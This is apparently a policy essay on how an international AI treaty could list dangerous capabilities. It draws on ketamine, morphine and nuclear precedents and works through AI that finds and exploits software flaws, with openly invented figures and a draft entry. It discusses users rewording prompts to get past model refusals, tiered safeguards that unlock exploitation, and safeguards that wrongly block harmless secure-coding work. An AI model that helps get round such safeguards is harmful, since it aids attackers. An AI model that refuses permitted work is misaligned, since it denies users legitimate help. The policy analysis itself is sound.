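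The commission must treat the WHO's assessment as "determinative as to medical and scientific matters", and must also bear in mind economic, social, legal and administrative factors. So doctors judge a drug's medical value and governments judge every other kind of value, both before the drug is listed. Under the Stockholm Convention, by contrast, experts ask about a chemical's usefulness only after they have found a danger.

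Schedule I, the strictest, allows only scientific and very limited medical use, in institutions that the government controls or has approved. Even Schedule IV, the lightest, requires licences to make or trade a drug and, for most patients, a prescription. The convention has no schedule that requires only reporting, and this mattered for ketamine.

### Ketamine

Ketamine is an anaesthetic that doctors can give safely with very little equipment. According to WHO (2015), it is often the only anaesthetic available in most developing countries. The Transnational Institute, a think tank, adds in *CND decision to schedule ketamine would undermine WHO treaty mandate* that this is true of most of their rural areas, where more than 2 billion people live. People also take ketamine for its hallucinogenic effects, and heavy use can destroy the bladder.

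In March 2014 China proposed adding ketamine to Schedule I. The Red Cross bodies objected in the ICRC's *Address to the 58th Session of the Commission of Narcotic Drugs* that this would in practice prohibit the drug, though they acknowledged a serious abuse problem in several Asian countries. The WHO's expert committee reviewed ketamine in June 2014 and advised against any international control because abuse didn't pose enough of a risk worldwide to justify it. The committee left countries with serious abuse problems free to control ketamine themselves, as long as surgeons could still get it.

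Governments then disagreed about whether the commission could list a drug against the WHO's advice. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Legal Opinion from the Office of Legal Affairs* (2015) concluded that it could, provided it had considered all the relevant factors. The UN's lawyers acknowledged that an official commentary from 1976 supported the opposite view. In the two most similar cases they found, the commission had not gone against the WHO. The O'Neill Institute, a health law centre at Georgetown University, published a commentary that agreed with the lawyers but argued that the economic and social factors also counted against listing ketamine. On that reading, a delegate who thought the WHO's advice was not binding could still have voted against listing it, to protect its use in surgery.

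The commission never voted on the substance of the proposal. The UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs' *Report on the fifty-eighth session* (2015) records that on 4 March 2015 China asked for Schedule IV instead, to avoid unduly affecting medical supplies in developing countries. China then suggested postponing the matter, and nine days later the commission agreed. CND Blog (2015) reported that in December the WHO's committee noted that abuse seemed to be declining in many countries and found no reason to reopen its advice.

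Ketamine is still not on the international list of controlled drugs. ACMD's *Ketamine* (2026), from the British government's drug advisers, gives the protection of medical access in poorer countries as the reason. But it also reports that leaving each country to set its own rules, when the legitimate trade is large, makes it easier for criminals to divert ketamine to illegal markets. The number of people seeking treatment for ketamine problems rose 12-fold in the decade to March 2025, and the advisers want the UK to consider supporting another WHO review.

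International control might not have prevented that rise. Britain had put ketamine under strict national control by June 2014, but use still grew. By 2015, clandestine laboratories were making most of the ketamine on illegal markets in Asia, and they would have ignored licensing rules. The benefit to surgery, by contrast, is large and fairly certain. The WHO's advice was probably right, but it left governments with no common control. If the convention had included a light schedule that required manufacturers to report their sales but placed no duties on hospitals, the commission could have protected surgery and made diversion easier to trace.

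The same argument may soon come up again. UNODC's *WHO* (2026), a notice from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime, announced that two more anaesthetics, etomidate and medetomidine, were due for a preliminary WHO review in October 2026.

### Car makers under the same rule

At the meeting where it postponed a decision on ketamine, the commission also considered two industrial chemicals, GBL and 1,4-butanediol, which the human body converts into the sedative GHB. The WHO called the risk from abuse especially serious, found no defined medical use for either chemical and recommended Schedule I.

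Several delegates replied that industry had no substitute for the two chemicals and that listing them would do unacceptable damage to trade and to industries such as car making and electronics. The commission decided by consensus not to add either one to Schedule I.

The delegates had a point, since Schedule I would have ruled out nearly all industrial use. But the commission could have considered one of the other three schedules, for which the convention lets countries permit industrial use under controls that last until nobody could abuse or recover the drug. The case shows that a rule that lets governments weigh economic factors will protect a car factory as readily as an operating theatre in rural Africa. Listing is much easier when no one has a use to defend. At the same meeting, the commission voted 47 to none to list mephedrone, a stimulant with no recognised medical use. In 2026 it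 listed three more substances with no such use, according to WHO (2026).

### Morphine

A 1961 treaty controls morphine but allows its medical use, and governments are supposed to make sure that patients can get it. The supply is still extremely unequal.

Low- and middle-income countries have more than 80% of the world's people but used 4,750 kg, or 14%, of the 33,547 kg of morphine that went directly to palliative care worldwide. IDPC's *INCB recommends increased morphine production for palliative care* (2025) reports these figures from the International Narcotics Control Board, which monitors the drug treaties. The board estimates that minimally adequate care in every region would take at least 43,000 kg a year.

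The shortage isn't due to a lack of morphine. Manufacturers turn 211,202 kg of it, about five times the 43,000 kg, into codeine, which is used mostly as a milder painkiller. A UN Ukraine press release describes the overall supply of pain medicines as sufficient, although many countries have trouble buying morphine.

The controls themselves partly explain the shortage of morphine in poor countries. Human Rights Watch (2014) reports that each shipment across a border needs import and export licences, and that many countries let doctors prescribe morphine only with a special permit. The WHO blames excessive regulation for limited use in most countries. A fact sheet from the International Association for the Study of Pain (IASP, 2025) also lists limited production, high costs and fear of addiction as causes. These sources can't show how much morphine poor countries would use if the treaty didn't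 exist. Comparing morphine, which is listed and scarce, with ketamine, which is unlisted and plentiful, wouldn't isolate the treaty's effect, because the two drugs differ in other ways, including how much doctors and patients fear addiction.

Poorer countries' access to medical opioids is improving but remains far below that of rich countries. UNODC's *Opioids for Medical Use* reports that the amount of controlled opioids available per person for medical use rose by 263% in low- and middle-income countries between 2015 and 2024, while it fell by 15% in rich countries. Poorer countries still had less than 6% of what rich countries had per person, but these figures imply that they had less than 1.5% in 2015. The same treaties applied throughout, so a listing doesn't necessarily leave poor countries without access. But decades of formal permission did very little for them until supply began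 to improve.

Scarcity also changes what people use. In low- and middle-income countries, three other opioids, mainly weaker ones, make up 87.7% of consumption, measured by strength. One of them is tramadol, which many of these countries don't control. According to UN Ukraine's press release, trafficking in pharmaceutical opioids is the main drug concern in Africa. Some places therefore have too many opioids on the street even though their hospitals are short of morphine. An AI treaty could produce something similar if it made a well-monitored synthesis planner too expensive for universities but left an unmonitored one available for anyone to download.

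### Access to AI in 2026

Developing countries already depend on foreign governments for advanced AI, even without a treaty. On 17 June 2026 China's top diplomat, Wang Yi, said Beijing was speeding up its plans for a global AI cooperation organisation, and he invited every country to join. *China pitches free AI for the developing world as the G7 debates* (Stan, 2026) describes China as offering cheap or free models. At the same time, the G7, a group of rich democracies, was ending a summit in France where it had discussed whether to give "trusted partners" access to leading American models.

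A country that belongs to neither camp, or wants to deal with both, can't be sure of keeping its access. This weakens the claim that a treaty would take away something developing countries now have. If G7 governments limit the best models to their partners, Malawi's university may lose the planner even without a listing. A treaty could even improve the university's position by requiring suppliers to judge applicants on security and purpose, regardless of their country's alliances. But a listing could also give suppliers a respectable excuse for restrictions they wanted anyway.

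Open models offer more independence. A university can download one, adapt it to a local language and keep using it if relations with the supplier's government go bad. However, open models trail closed ones in performance by some months, and the university still needs hardware to run them. A ban on releasing the weights of models with a listed capability would remove this option. Poor countries would lose more from this than rich ones, whose researchers can usually pay for a closed model. But poor countries would also gain from the ban if it kept a weapon away from people they can't defend themselves against.

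Suppose village schools in Malawi also teach maths with an AI tutor that runs on a foreign company's general-purpose model. The tutor doesn't need to plan chemical syntheses, so an entry that covered only the planner wouldn't affect it. A cap on training could stop a better tutor from replacing it. Requiring a licence from everyone who uses a powerful general-purpose model could do more immediate damage, because a village school would have to follow the same rules as a chemical laboratory.

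### Leaving a capability off the list

A treaty could treat access as a reason not to list a capability, just as concern about access kept ketamine off the international drug control lists. This creates no paperwork for poor countries and needs no new institution. But it also removes the control for everyone, including rich companies that could easily comply and criminals who will take advantage.

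Leaving a capability off the list to protect access makes sense only when even the lightest available control would cut off the users the treaty is meant to protect. That was a reasonable fear about ketamine, because even Schedule IV, the lightest schedule, required licences. If an AI treaty had a grade that required only reports, the developer would file them and a university in Malawi would have nothing to do. Drafters who want to protect access should therefore include a very light grade and put its duties on the developer. They would then have little reason to leave a dangerous capability off the list for the sake of users in developing states.

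### Exempting products and uses

A general exemption for medical or educational use would be better than a ban, but the example of morphine shows that it may achieve little on its own. Someone still has to sell the product at a price users can afford and with paperwork they can handle.

The 1971 convention has a more practical rule for medicines that contain a listed drug. A country can exempt a product from most controls if the product carries at most a negligible risk of abuse and nobody can easily recover a harmful quantity of the drug from it. The manufacturer still needs a licence and has to allow inspections. The country must tell the UN what is in the product, and the commission can end the exemption. Products that contain a Schedule I drug don't qualify.

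An AI equivalent of an exempt preparation could be a maths tutor built on a model that can also plan chemical syntheses. The developer would need a licence under the treaty, but schools could use the tutor without one. To qualify for the exemption, the developer would have to show that pupils can't get synthesis plans from the tutor by rewording their questions. That is harder than showing that nobody can extract a drug from a tablet, since users have often found ways around a model's refusals. The review committee should test the tutor itself and withdraw the exemption if someone gets past its safeguards.

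Developing states' access also depends on who grants exemptions. The draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* gives five of the council's 15 seats to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to members elected from across the world's regions. An exemption for medical technology needs ten votes, so the five permanent members could block one with the help of a single other member. The 1971 convention lets each country exempt a preparation within its own borders, which is better for a government with few allies. An AI treaty could likewise let each country exempt, within its borders, products that the committee has tested.

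An opt-out helps importers much less. Under the 1971 convention, a country has 180 days to declare that exceptional circumstances prevent it from applying all the controls on a newly listed drug. It must give reasons and keep a minimum set of controls. But the country that exports the drug remains bound unless it opts out too. If Malawi opted out of a licensing requirement for synthesis planners and the United States didn't, an American developer would still have to refuse a Malawian university that had no licence.

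### Supervised access and money

Supervised access deals with that problem. An approved organisation would hold one licence for all its users and run the planner on a secure, logged server, so researchers would get its answers without access to its weights.

If the server costs $5 million a year and serves 500 small laboratories, each laboratory's share is $10,000, a twentieth of the $200,000 the university in Malawi would have paid for its own licence. The logs also help protect Malawi from misuse, which an unsupervised exemption would not do.

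The main drawback is that countries would depend on whoever runs the server, who could cut them off during a political dispute or read their research. Drafters could reduce this risk by putting servers in several regions under the treaty's secretariat, encrypting the logs and allowing a suspension only on evidence of misuse. They should also set a deadline for answering applications. The *If Anyone Builds It* draft counts 30 days without a reply from its agency as approval of a medium-sized training run, although the agency can extend the period as often as it likes. For access to a supervised planner, one extension would be enough. Automatic approval would be safe only for users who had already passed an identity check.

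The draft in *If Anyone Builds It* funds the agency's regular budget through compulsory contributions from members, but it leaves support for beneficial uses of safe AI to voluntary ones, which governments tend to cut when money is short. A levy would be a more dependable way to pay for developing states' access. If the planner is worth $10 billion a year to drug companies, a 0.1% levy would raise $10 million, enough for two such servers. Some of the money should go to poison treatment and fraud investigation, because poorer countries need protection from misuse as well as access.

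Supervised access suits a specialised capability with a few thousand users. It would be a bad way to provide software-writing AI to hundreds of millions of people, and a light control on developers would be much simpler in that case.

### The promise in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Many supporters of an AI treaty would like to copy a bargain from the 1970 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT). Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, Article IV recognised their "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and committed members to help where they could, with due consideration for developing regions. If Anyone Builds It notes that the treaty now has 191 parties and generally gets credit for limiting the number of nuclear states. The promise probably helped to attract members, though security guarantees and pressure from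 allies did too.

Countries have kept the promise in part. The International Atomic Energy Agency helps developing countries with cancer radiotherapy, crop breeding and water management, funded mostly by voluntary government contributions. Suppliers have been much less willing to share the technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, which can produce material for bombs. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict such sales, and developing countries have complained ever since that the group limits a right the treaty gave them. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction on nuclear trade, although India had never joined the NPT. Countries that had given up nuclear weapons in return for access then had reason to question what they had gained by joining.

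Governments have also disputed the wording. Iran has long cited Article IV to defend its enrichment programme, while others have argued that the right depends on complying with the rest of the treaty. A broad right to "peaceful AI" would invite the same dispute, because a general-purpose model has both peaceful and dangerous uses.

The draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It promises less. Its preamble includes the phrase "seeking to preserve access" to the benefits of AI, and its first article bars non-members from the supervised activities reserved for parties. That gives countries a reason to join, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply them with those benefits.

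An AI treaty should make measurable promises of access. For example, it could commit members to provide a stated number of hours on supervised systems each year, answer applications within 30 days and pay a fixed share of the costs. Nuclear trade is a possible model for limiting that access. A country can run a power station on imported fuel without owning an enrichment plant, and a university can similarly use a planner's answers without holding its weights. Some governments will find this arrangement humiliating, as some do with nuclear fuel, but it would still give patients in Malawi the drug. The treaty should also let the conference suspend a supplier's own privileges if it fails to provide the promised access.

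### Telling a need from an exporter's interest

Companies and the governments that host them have a reason to argue that listing a capability would hurt poor countries. A developer that wants to keep selling its planner without a licence can make a more persuasive case by citing the needs of a hospital in Malawi than by citing its own revenue. A similar problem arose when farming countries objected to pesticide listings, since some of them may have been protecting producers as well as farmers.

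The claim about ketamine was convincing because the people who made it treated patients, named the use, explained that no affordable alternative existed and described what each control would do. The Red Cross also had no commercial interest in the drug. A seller's claim can also be right. If the maths tutor's developer ran a randomised trial showing that pupils learned more with it, that would be stronger evidence than a minister's letter of thanks, because other researchers could repeat the trial.

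The economic panel could test a claim by offering supervised access, through a server, at a price the user can afford. If a university says it needs the planner to design malaria drugs, this access should meet that need. If only the developer still objects, the claim was probably meant to protect its sales. But the panel shouldn't treat a refusal from the university as proof of bad faith. The university's internet connection may be unreliable, or its government may have good reason to fear that a foreign power will switch the server off. The secretariat can try to fix these problems.

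The panel should also hear from the people whom misuse would harm, because developing countries don't all want the same thing. China, which had a serious problem with ketamine abuse, asked for controls on the drug, and other governments supported listing it. If the panel asked only health ministries about the planner, it would not hear from the police who would have to respond to an attack.

Once a control is in force, the secretariat should publish how many people in low-income countries use the listed capability, compared with the number before the listing and with use in rich countries. Drug agencies produce such figures for opioids, but only began decades after the treaty. In its annual report, INCB (2026) again drew attention to the concentration of pain relief in North America and Europe. The AI treaty's conference should receive its first figures within a year. If users in poor countries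 have dropped out while those in rich countries carry on, the conference should have to change the control or pay for more access.

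## A worked listing: AI that finds software vulnerabilities

AI that finds and exploits software flaws without human help is a hard test for any listing rule, because defenders need the same skill as attackers. A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets someone make the program do what its owner never intended, such as release a hospital's patient records. The hospital's software supplier and criminals both look for the mistake, the supplier to repair it and criminals to break in.

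Suppose a member state proposes in December 2026 to list this capability. The review committee gathers evidence of its danger, and the economic panel separately gathers evidence of its value. The evidence in both files is real, but the figures in the later comparison of rules are invented.

### The danger file

Official warnings became more urgent during 2026. On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US, said advanced AI was likely to increase cyber risk over the coming months, according to *Five Eyes on AIs* (2026), a summary by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. By late November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had observed "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive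 Frameworks* (2026), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, reported numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and critical infrastructure operators. Four days later, the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026) described a broad shift towards largely automated attacks.

The agencies largely agree that attackers who use AI now work faster, reach more targets and spend less. But the NCSC said none of the weaknesses these attackers exploited was new, and CISA said the tools change neither the attackers' techniques nor the flaws they target. The NCSC also thought ordinary good practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

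The proposal covers AI that finds flaws nobody knew about, and OpenAI has reported that its Astra model can do this against well-defended systems. But the attacks described in the British and American warnings exploit flaws that were already known. The committee therefore has strong evidence that the capability exists, but its evidence of harm concerns a less advanced use of AI. It needn't wait for a worse attack before it recommends listing, but it should tell the conference which evidence supports which claim.

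Much of what attackers use is also beyond the reach of a new listing. The NCSC attributes attackers' low costs largely to freely available attack software, combined with cheap open models or illegally resold access to closed ones. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, concludes that it isn't practical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, and advises policymakers to focus on the consequences of misuse. For example, according to ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), people began to abuse one open-source security-testing tool within weeks of its release in July, and it disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub on 8 October. A count from June to late November found 8,427 exposed control panels for the tool, some of them belonging to researchers, and 7,596 of the panels first appeared after the tool had left GitHub.

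The file has no good count of attacks. CISA declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*), and the FBI named no victims. The trend is also uncertain. In early November, British officials said that flaws were being found much faster but that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC reported the marked rise in attacks. The two statements may be about different things, since criminals can use AI to exploit old flaws.

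The committee should also count the capability's benefits for defence, because repairing flaws reduces the same kind of harm that attacks cause. For now, these benefits don't cancel the danger. Rescorla thinks the situation favours attackers and may do so for some time. David Chismon of the NCSC expects the same in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

### The value file

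The best-documented benefits come from Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos model so they could secure important software before attackers had similar tools. About 50 partners joined in April 2026, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more in June. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the project found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. Anthropic's scanning of open-source software found another 5,500 by October. Users had rated more than 33,000 of all these flaws as high-severity or critical, and Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey.

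But finding these flaws makes people safer only once someone repairs them. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, examined Anthropic's public record of the flaws it has reported. On 2 November the record contained 37,966 findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. In the previous eight weeks Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

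The record probably understates the repairs. Garrity traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic, twice the number marked as fixed, and a partner that repairs its own product may never report the repair there. Evidence from outside the company is more encouraging. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. He said AI was helping people find and fix flaws faster than ever, but not how many of these repairs depended on it.

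Some findings also waste defenders' time. The volunteers behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess the other nine. The panel should subtract that wasted time from the benefit. It should also ask for better data, since Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic wouldn't release the details outsiders need to check its figures.

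Garrity found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 flaws, and he takes this as a sign that the danger is overstated. It might equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, or that criminals don't need new flaws while the old ones still work. The panel can't estimate the project's value from this number.

The slow repairs do help to estimate forgone value. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said in May that AI found flaws so fast that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and repair them. If maintainers already have months of reports waiting, a control that makes a new user wait three weeks for access will delay few repairs. Other defensive uses may lose even less. *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes AI that detects intrusions and automates the response. A company could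 do much of that without a model that can break into systems.

Anthropic has also tested giving different users different access to the same model. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work, but vetted users can apply for one of three tiers with weaker safeguards. In a test of one model on 50 tasks, reported by The Hacker News, the safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users in the most restricted tier and none for users in the middle tier. The model completed 34 of the tasks in the middle tier, as many as with no safeguards. This is good evidence that a developer can vary access by tier, but not that it can tell a defender from a criminal with forged documents.

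### Four rules on the same facts

All four rules below use these invented figures:

- The system finds and exploits a flaw without help in 35% of the committee's test systems.
- A severe attack would cost $400 billion.
- The yearly chance of a severe attack is 6% if attackers can use the system. It is 5.2% if they have only what they can already download, and 2% if they have only the tools of 2023. Defenders have the system in every case.
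- The system is worth $60 billion a year to companies and their customers. This leaves out any severe attacks it prevents, so that nobody counts them twice.

The possible controls are a duty to report, *verified access*, a licence for every user, and a ban. Under verified access, the developer blocks exploitation for everyone except defenders who prove their identity and purpose. A licence for every user is broader, because even a bakery that only wants its website checked must apply. The effects below are also invented.

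| Control | Yearly chance of a severe attack | Damage avoided per year | Value lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | – | – |
| Reporting | 5.9% | $0.4 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Verified access | 5.5% | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| Licence for every user | 5.4% | $2.4 billion | $12 billion |
| Ban | 6.4% | –$1.6 billion | $40 billion |

A ban makes a severe attack more likely in this example. Attackers lose the system, which lowers the chance by 0.8 points, but defenders lose it too, and the flaws they fail to repair add 1.2 points. A ban on a synthesis planner would be much less likely to increase the risk in this way, because the planner mostly helps people who have nothing to do with preventing nerve agent attacks.

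Under a **hazard-alone** rule, the treaty lists any system that succeeds on at least 20% of the tests and requires every user to have a licence, regardless of the system's economic value. This system scores 35%, so the conference lists it. Licensing lowers the chance of a severe attack to 5.4% and costs $12 billion a year. The rule is simple to apply and hard to manipulate, but it gives the conference no way to notice that verified access would have reduced the risk nearly as much for a twelfth of the cost.

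When the treaty weighs value at admission, the committee compares the system's expected damage with its total value. The expected damage is 6% of $400 billion, or $24 billion a year. The value is $60 billion, so the system stays off the list and its developer doesn't have to report it. The result would change if the value were below $24 billion, and honest estimates could easily differ by that much. By Garrity's figures, someone who valued the system by the flaws on Anthropic's record would get a figure 175 times that of someone who counted only the recorded repairs. Drafters could improve the rule by using forgone value instead. Verified access would then pass, since it costs $1 billion and avoids $2 billion of damage, but the conference would have to choose a control before it knew whether to list the system.

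**Added risk over available tools** also keeps the system off the list. The treaty lists anything that adds at least 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a severe attack, and this system adds only 0.8 points to the chance with tools attackers can already download. If the chance with those tools were 5.0% instead of 5.2%, the conference would list the system. No expert can measure a difference that small. RUSI, a British defence think tank, expects this class of capability to spread, which would keep raising the baseline, and points to similar systems from OpenAI and a Chinese security company. Under this rule, a capability becomes less likely to be listed as it spreads.

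Finally, the treaty can require the conference to list capabilities by danger alone and consider value only when it chooses the control. The committee finds that attackers' chances have risen by 4 points from the fixed 2023 baseline, so the conference lists the capability. The 6% chance is below the 8% upper limit the conference has set for an attack of this size, so it may now consider costs. Moving from reporting to verified access would cost another $0.9 billion and avoid another $1.6 billion of damage. Moving from there to a licence for every user would cost another $11 billion and avoid only another $0.4 billion of damage. The conference can reasonably call that cost grossly disproportionate, so it chooses verified access.

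| Rule | Listed? | Control | Single figure that would reverse the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard alone | Yes | Licence for every user | A test score below 20%, not 35% |
| Value weighed at admission | No | None | A total value below $24 billion, not $60 billion |
| Added risk over available tools | No | None | A 5.0% chance with available tools, not 5.2% |
| Danger first, then value | Yes | Verified access | Listing: a chance above 5% with 2023 tools, not 2%. Control: a severe attack costing under $225 billion, not $400 billion |

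Different rules would do better if the figures changed. If a severe attack cost more than $11 trillion, licensing every user would pass the break-even test, and the hazard-only rule would have imposed it without waiting for an economic study. The net gain from verified access is only $1 billion a year, so if insurers responded to the listing by refusing cover and this cost companies more than that, the world would have been better off without the listing.

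However, the choice between the rules doesn't depend entirely on the invented numbers. Under the fourth rule, a wrong economic estimate leads the conference to choose too light or too heavy a control, which it can correct at the next review. If the same error occurs at admission, governments may learn nothing about who runs the system, so they would have less evidence to correct the mistake.

### The draft entry

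Under the fourth rule, the conference might adopt this text:

1. This entry covers any AI system that, once a person has named a target, finds and exploits flaws in at least 20% of the review committee's test systems without further help. It covers both known and unknown flaws. The committee tests each model with the best supporting software available.
2. Developers report a listed system to the secretariat before they offer it to anyone outside the company. They block exploitation for everyone except verified defenders, log what those defenders do and cut off anyone who resells access. They don't publish the system's weights for six months after reporting it.
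3. A verified defender is a person or organisation that has proved its identity and either maintains the software it tests or has the owner's written permission. National authorities decide applications within 30 days and give reasons for refusing one. Verification lasts for a year and covers only the systems it names.
4. A company that sells a security product built on a listed system may register for a six-month exemption while it verifies its existing customers. The conference may extend this exemption once, by three months.
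5. Each member may name a national response team, which receives supervised access free of charge. A levy of 0.1% of the system's estimated value pays for this access and for repairs to widely used open-source software. Low-income members have first claim on the money for installing repairs.
6. Members report the number of AI-assisted attacks they have investigated every three months. The conference reviews this entry on 1 July 2027 and every year after that. It also meets within 30 days if anyone publishes the weights of an equally capable system.

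The phrase about naming a target matters because people still choose the targets and supervise the attacks, according to ThreatRoundup. An entry would miss these attacks if it required complete independence, or if it covered only unknown flaws, since the attacks exploit known ones. The committee also has to test a model with supporting software, because attackers combine fairly ordinary models with tools that direct them. A model that fails the test alone may pass with such a tool.

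The exemption for verified defenders in paragraph 2 has to cover exploitation, because a maintainer often needs to show that a flaw is real before repairing it. Anthropic gives this as a reason to apply to its own programme, which also accepts independent researchers and open-source maintainers. Drafters should include both groups too, because much important software depends on a few volunteers with no company supporting them.

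Under the draft, developers would no longer decide who counts as a defender. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how selective access lets these companies help decide which defenders can use the strongest tools. A developer that sells its own security products could refuse a competitor or respond to its largest customers first. Some governments sponsor attackers and could verify their own spies as defenders. The requirement for the owner's permission limits this, because few owners would let a foreign intelligence service break in. Another member should also be able to ask the secretariat to inspect the logs, though a determined government could still forge a permission.

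Delaying publication of the weights by six months gives defenders a head start, but Glasswing's record suggests that they may not use it well. In its first seven months, the project recorded tens of thousands of findings but very few repairs. The levy therefore pays for repairs as well as access. At the invented value of $60 billion, it would raise $60 million a year. In August, Anthropic created a fund worth $35 million in credits for using its models, according to ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026). Credits can help volunteers write repairs, but they don't pay volunteers for the time they spend checking that the repairs work.

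Poorer states need specific terms because restricted releases have reached few countries so far. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that Glasswing's expansion covered organisations in more than 15 countries. Other countries still benefit when a partner repairs widely used software. But a hospital in Malawi is protected only after someone installs the repair, and software written for Malawi's tax office is unlikely to interest a foreign partner. The national response team could use its access to check the tax office's software.

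### Signs that the decision has gone wrong

The conference should decide before the first review what evidence would make it change the entry. Otherwise, governments will defend whatever they voted for.

Temporary exemptions that never end are one warning sign. The exemption for security products should have expired everywhere within nine months. If companies are asking for a third extension, or have registered again under a new name, the conference should find out whether verification is impossible for them or merely inconvenient. It should also compare how much exploitation takes place under these exemptions and under verified access, because if most of it is exempt, attackers can get access through the least careful reseller.

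Verification could also become a formality. A country that approves every application within an hour is probably not checking any of them. The secretariat could test for this by sending false applications, as banks do to test their own controls, and by counting how many attacks investigators trace to verified accounts. A few such attacks would justify better checks. If there were many, the committee would have been wrong to estimate that verified access lowers the chance of an attack by half a point, and the conference would have to choose again.

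Losing defenders is a less visible failure, because volunteers who give up on an application don't usually complain to a treaty secretariat. The secretariat should publish how many maintainers, small companies and users in low-income countries have access, how long they waited, and how many used similar tools before the listing. It should also ask ordinary programmers how often a model refuses harmless work. Anthropic says its safeguards still block some secure coding by mistake, and if a treaty fined developers for letting attackers through, developers would have a reason to block more.

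The quarterly attack figures would show whether the control still has a purpose. If nearly all attackers are using models they downloaded, verified access costs defenders $1 billion a year and stops almost nobody, so the conference should reduce the control to reporting and spend the levy on repairs. It should make that change before July if suppliers of hospital software are waiting months for verification while criminals download an equally good model.
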